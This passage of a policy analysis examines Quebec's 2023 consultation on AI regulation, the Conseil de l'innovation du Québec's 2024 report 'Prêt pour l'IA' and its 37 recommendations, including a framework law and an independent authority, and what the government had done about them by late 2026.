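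The audience could comment in an online chat throughout the day, and people in the room and online could question the speakers during the question periods. The Council also set up a digital wall where it asked people for their hopes or fears about the regulation of AI in Quebec, what pleased or worried them in the proposals they were hearing, and one word describing a Quebec shaped by AI. It promised to use the answers to inform its final report, and later published them with the questionnaire responses.

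### The theme without a session

Theme 6, on Quebec's international role, had no session, and neither of its co-leads, Valérie Pisano and Catherine Régis, was on the programme. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le rôle du Québec dans l'encadrement international de l'IA* (2024), the dossier for the theme, contains workshop notes but no forum slides. The theme had also drawn little public attention in the summer, receiving 6% of the 365 additional contributions on particular themes.

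Yet this group made one of the boldest proposals in the exercise, that Quebec help create a "CERN" for AI in Montreal, a shared public computing centre modelled on the European physics laboratory. Friendly countries such as Sweden, Norway and New Zealand could use it to depend less on American companies for computing power. The dossier describes a proposal by the non-profit LAION for machines with 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train AI. The group argued that Quebec had the expertise, climate and clean energy for such a centre, but some participants pointed out that the province already had trouble managing demand for electricity. People without any expertise in AI could reasonably have an opinion on whether to use scarce electricity this way, and the forum would have been a good place to ask them.

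### Consultation or presentation

The Council's description of the forum changed over time. In April the Gouvernement du Québec had promised forums at which civil society could contribute. In October the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec wrote that the event was meant to "validate" and enrich the directions from its work. By 2 November the booklet described it as a place to meet and exchange ideas, and "not a public consultation".

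The same booklet invited participants to enrich the preliminary directions, which is hard to distinguish from consulting them. Diane Poitras, the privacy regulator who had taken part in theme 1, understood it that way. She told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the aim had been to test each group's preliminary findings and recommendations and get feedback to improve them. The disclaimer was still useful because it warned people not to expect the Council to treat their comments as formal submissions. But it also lowered the standard for judging the event, six months after the government had promised more.

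Lahcen Fatah, an ethicist of technology and doctoral student, criticised the forum in *Quebec can become a leader in responsible artificial intelligence* (2024), an article for the magazine Policy Options. He welcomed the prospect of a Quebec law but described the forum as "a series of speeches interspersed with a few brief questions from the audience". He also wrote that the panel lacked diversity, that the Council had chosen it by unclear criteria, and that the event left no room for dialogue among citizens, civil society, researchers and business.

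The timetable only partly supports this. It set aside 140 minutes for exchanges with the public, compared with 230 minutes for talks before the closing speech. If the day ran to schedule, there was time for more than a few brief questions. Fatah is right about the format, though. People could ask the panel questions, but the programme had no small-group discussions or other sessions in which members of the public could work through disagreements together.

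The larger difficulty was that the forum came late in the process. Only one of the four joint sessions on the recommendations, on 27 November, came after it, and the report went to the government in January. The Council and the co-leads could still have reworded a recommendation, changed its priority or dropped one that was poorly received. The Council's staff were also still writing and could act on a comment without a meeting. But they had hardly any time to reopen a question such as whether Quebec needed a new law, which the theme 1 group had spent five months on, or to consult the experts again about an idea raised at the forum.

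The Council's final activity report does not identify any recommendation that changed because of the forum. The aims listed in the booklet for the day included finding issues the experts had missed, as subjects for "travaux futurs" (future work).

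## The report of January 2024 and what the government has done since

Fitzgibbon had said in April 2023 that recommendations could follow that autumn. The Council handed them to the economy ministry in January 2024 and published them on 5 February in the report *Prêt pour l'IA*. The principal authors, Sarah Gagnon-Turcotte and Réjean Roy, worked under Sirois's direction.

The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec opens its summary with a danger that the six themes had left out, citing the March 2023 letter that called for a pause. It then argues that years of leaving digital technology alone have already done harm, through disinformation, discrimination and surveillance, and that Quebec should join the governments that are starting to intervene.

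The text shows signs of haste. The Council printed its recommendation on labour law at the start of the governance chapter, where it meant to recommend a framework law. It also described the negotiations on the European Union's AI law as unfinished, though the negotiators had reached a deal on 8 December 2023. So the Council had probably written most of that chapter by early December, within days of its last session with the co-leads.

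### The 37 recommendations

The Council made 12 priority recommendations and 25 complementary ones. All of them fall under five headings except the twelfth priority, which calls for an interim steering committee.

| Heading | Priority recommendations | Complementary recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | A framework law; an independent authority to apply it | 4, including transparency as a guiding principle and a permanent forum for regulators, civil society and the AI sector |
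| Anticipate | A review of labour law and social policy | 8, on work, elections, culture, copyright and the environment |
| Train | AI literacy from kindergarten to university; a programme to train trainers | 3, including a reference list of AI skills |
| Propel | More research funding; support for companies that make safety and certification tools; more computing power and a "CERN" for AI; a bank of Quebec cultural data; a data-sharing strategy | 4, including a strategy for taking part in international standards work |
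| Position | "AI for Quebec", a funded programme of strategic projects in public bodies | 6, including a public register of the state's AI systems and a tool for assessing their risks |

Five of the twelve priorities would support research, companies, computing or data, and three concern governance (the law, the authority and the committee). One law could matter more than five programmes, so the count doesn't make the exercise a subsidy plan. The difference in detail is more revealing. The Council proposed at least 100 to 120 million Canadian dollars a year for "AI for Quebec", scaling down what the American federal government spent on AI contracts in 2022. That spending is a weak guide to what Quebec needs, but the ministry had a number to discuss. The Council gave no figure for the authority and left its resources to later work.

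Some workshop participants had suggested work for the organisers, but none of the 37 recommendations (which do not include the extra one on intellectual property) gives the Council a new task. Research institutes such as Mila and IVADO would still benefit from more research money.

### What the framework law would do

The law would cover the development, distribution and use of AI, the broad scope that the theme 1 group had proposed. The Council also turned the group's risk-based approach into four levels. The law would ban uses at the top level. High-risk uses, such as biometric identification in aviation or health, would have to meet binding rules. For limited-risk uses, such as customer-service chatbots, organisations would have to tell people that they were dealing with a machine. Harmless tools, at the bottom level, would face no particular controls.

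Someone would have to assess each use of AI. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec expected that anticipating all the risks would be extremely hard and ranking them nearly as hard. It also wrote that the framework's effectiveness and durability would depend on that ranking.

One reason for an authority independent of the executive is that it could revise the classification as systems became more capable. The authority would write at least some of the regulations, carry out inspections, handle complaints and impose administrative penalties. The Council wanted penalties that would deter large technology companies without discouraging start-ups. Its main model for the authority was the Autorité des marchés financiers, Quebec's financial regulator, which has broad powers and technical expertise.

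Some of the theme 1 experts had worried about cost and bureaucracy, and the Council partly addressed their concerns by leaving open whether Quebec should create a body or choose an existing one. In either case, the authority would coordinate other regulators, such as the privacy and human rights commissions, and draw on their expertise.

A shortage of experts could still undermine the plan. Some questionnaire respondents doubted that the government could acquire the expertise to audit AI. In its chapter on the public service, the Council cites starting salaries of 150,000 to 200,000 dollars for new AI graduates and acknowledges that the government struggles to compete. It suggests bonuses and new job categories for the public service, but a regulator would recruit from the same pool of experts.

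Until the proposed law passed, existing law would continue to apply to AI, including privacy law, civil liability and the protection of fundamental rights. The Council thought these rules had gaps. For example, a victim of a biased algorithm may have to prove how an opaque system worked, and current law does not clearly define how to do that or what compensation should follow.

The steering committee was meant to work in the interim. The Council wanted the government to set it up within three months of receiving the report, with members from the AI field, business, civil society, the civil service and regulatory bodies. They would draw up an action plan with a timetable, publish guidance on good practice and support the drafting of the framework. The Council called the committee the "beta" version of the authority. It was a sensible way to avoid years of waiting, but its guidance would bind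 nobody, so people harmed by AI would gain no new rights until the legislature acted.

### From the groups and the public to the report

The Council took the framework law and the authority almost unchanged from the theme 1 group. It also kept the exception for generative and other very capable systems, which has its own heading in the group's dossier (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2024), but did not make it a recommendation. It also seems to have respected the co-leads' objection to the phrase "responsible AI". Where it quotes the UN-Habitat definition, it adds in square brackets that it is the development or use of a system that can be responsible or irresponsible.

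The "CERN" for AI became part of a priority recommendation even though it came from the theme 6 group, which had no session at the forum. The group had imagined a centre in Montreal, while the Council recommends an international organisation with one of its branches in Quebec. The Council hoped that such a body, free of commercial pressure, could build ambitious systems for purposes such as health and education.

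The Council also agreed with artists who had answered the questionnaire, and their answers may have influenced it. It urged Quebec to work with Ottawa to stop developers from putting artists' work, images and voices into generative models without consent. Quebec could not do this alone because Ottawa is responsible for copyright. The recommendation does not mention payment, which many of the artists had wanted as a minimum.

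Legal liability was the most popular form of regulation in the questionnaire, favoured in more than a third of the answers, yet none of the 37 recommendations settles who should pay when an AI system causes harm. The closest is a proposal to put responsibility criteria into government tenders and research programmes. The Council wrote that the chain of liability still needed clarifying, and the authority it proposed could fine offenders, but a fine does not compensate a victim. The omission is understandable, given how divided the supporters of liability were.

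In spring 2023 the FNEEQ, a teachers' federation, called for an urgent moratorium on developing AI systems, to give governments time to make rules. A minority of the questionnaire respondents also asked for one. The Council cites the March 2023 letter as a reason to regulate but does not recommend any pause. A province could not have stopped a laboratory in California, but it could have supported the call or held back its own adoption of AI. The Council instead recommended accelerating adoption. It came closest to addressing the worry behind the letter when it included AI safety among the subjects that deserved more research money.

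Some of the theme 5 proposals were also weakened or left out. Participants in the environment workshop wanted society to give up certain uses of AI, but the recommendations on the environment are about research, better measurement and help for organisations to reduce their footprint. The request to make digital platforms open their data to researchers is not among the recommendations.

The Council revived the idea of a parliamentary inquiry, which the government had rejected in June 2023. It suggested that the National Assembly could ask an existing committee to study AI, or set up a cross-party group like the one in the British Parliament. The suggestion appears in the body of the report but not among its recommendations.

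### How people received it

In his foreword, Sirois called the reflection a first step towards a governance framework that would protect rights while encouraging innovation. He praised the government for starting an effort on a scale "encore inégalée dans le monde" (still unequalled in the world) and asked readers to do everything in their power to carry out the recommendations. Unlike in his November preface, he named work, democracy, the environment and culture as areas that AI would disrupt. He did not mention a law, although a law was the first recommendation. Frantz Saintellemy, a member of the Council's board and the head of a technology company, was more direct in his own foreword, writing that Quebec needed "la régulation appropriée" (the appropriate regulation).

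In a statement, Caroline Senneville, president of the CSN, a large union confederation, said the unions agreed with the minister, Fitzgibbon, on the need for governance based on trust, which would let Quebec develop AI ethically while limiting job losses. She also said the government wanted to entrust the future law to an independent authority. The Council had recommended this, but her passing remark is weak evidence that the minister had accepted the recommendation.

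The CSN broadly welcomed the report and wanted a framework law as soon as possible, provided that unions and workers were central to drafting and applying it, because workers would feel the effects first. It also wanted workers to have a right to a human decision, as in European data protection law. The Council had partly addressed the involvement of unions by proposing that employers, unions and others discuss AI within an existing labour-market commission. But its proposed membership for the steering committee named business and included unions only implicitly, under "civil society", so the CSN had reason to insist on a role for unions.

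The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec (2024) said it was delighted to have contributed. Its president, Sophie Larivière-Mantha, had co-written the theme 1 group's argument for a law, but the order's statement doesn't mention a law. She spoke of "enormous challenges" in governance and protecting the public, and hoped the actions to come would promote responsible use. The order promised to identify measures to guide its members.

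Praise from other participants is also weak evidence of the report's quality. IVADO's *Prêt pour l'IA report* (2024) calls the report "visionary" and notes how well it fits IVADO's research programme, but IVADO's head had been a co-lead on investment. The observatory Obvia (2024), whose director had also been a co-lead, cautioned that Quebec's framework would have to take account of standards adopted elsewhere if the province wanted to stay attractive and competitive.

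Lawyers raised the same issue. *Ready for AI*, a commentary from the Canadian business law firm BLG, calls the Council's rigorous approach "especially praiseworthy" but warns that a new bill would create interoperability problems with the drafts under study elsewhere. The Council had tried to deal with this by asking for a law that could go further than federal and international rules but would not contradict them. A company could still face extra obligations, though that is hard to avoid if the law is to cover anything the others miss.

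### What the government did

The government moved fastest on the public register, one of the complementary recommendations. On 29 February 2024, Caire announced that public bodies had to declare their AI projects. This is a useful start, because the government cannot publish a register without knowing which systems exist. However, the declarations go to the ministry, and the Council had asked for a register that citizens could consult.

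By June 2026, 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 AI projects, ranging from automation and image processing to prediction and decision support. Jonathan Kelly, an assistant deputy minister at the digital ministry, gave the figure in *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire*, a news agency report of 22 August 2026 in L'Écho de Laval. The total shows that the state is using AI widely, but not how many of the systems could affect someone's rights. The Council's risk levels were meant to identify those systems.

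Kelly also explained that the government had dropped a plan to put a generative chatbot on its main website because a trial in 2024 had produced too many errors. The ministry decided to use such tools internally first, for example to help call-centre staff find answers faster, and Kelly gave no date for opening them to the public. The Council had wanted this sort of caution, and the government exercised it without a new law. However, the government could reverse the decision at any time, and the decision did not affect private companies.

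The framework law does not appear to have reached the National Assembly by early December 2026, almost three years after the Council asked for work on it to begin without delay. Kelly told the agency that the government was "en action" on AI and pointed to projects inside the administration. By then, the two ministers most closely involved were no longer in the cabinet. Fitzgibbon had left politics in September 2024, and Caire had resigned from the cabinet in February 2025.

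The federal Bill C-27 died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and in 2026 the law firm Osler's *Trouver le juste équilibre* still described Canada as having no overall framework for regulating AI. This strengthens the argument for a Quebec law. In 2024 the Council could present its proposal as filling the gaps in the federal bill, but now the larger companies that the bill would have regulated have no AI-specific statute to follow either. The bill's death also weakens BLG's concern about conflicting drafts, at least within Canada.

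A new government took office in Quebec in October 2026 under Paul St-Pierre Plamondon of the Parti Québécois. On 21 October he appointed Anne Nguyen, a newly elected member, as minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs. According to *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026), a report by the regional radio station CIME, he had praised her expertise in AI during the campaign. Nguyen is the obvious person to take up the Council's proposals, but her appointment does not commit the government to a framework law.

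Sirois has kept his post through these changes. After the report came out, he welcomed the government's measures on AI in public administration. A Gouvernement du Québec release that linked to *Prêt pour l'IA* quotes him as calling them another important step in the "responsible and ambitious" development of AI, words he had also used in April 2023. He does not seem to have campaigned publicly for the framework law in 2025 or 2026. On 1 December 2026, still chief innovator, he spoke on Montreal radio about the culture of innovation, which he defined as wanting to surpass oneself (98.5, *La culture d'innovation, c'est d'avoir le goût de se dépasser*, 2026).
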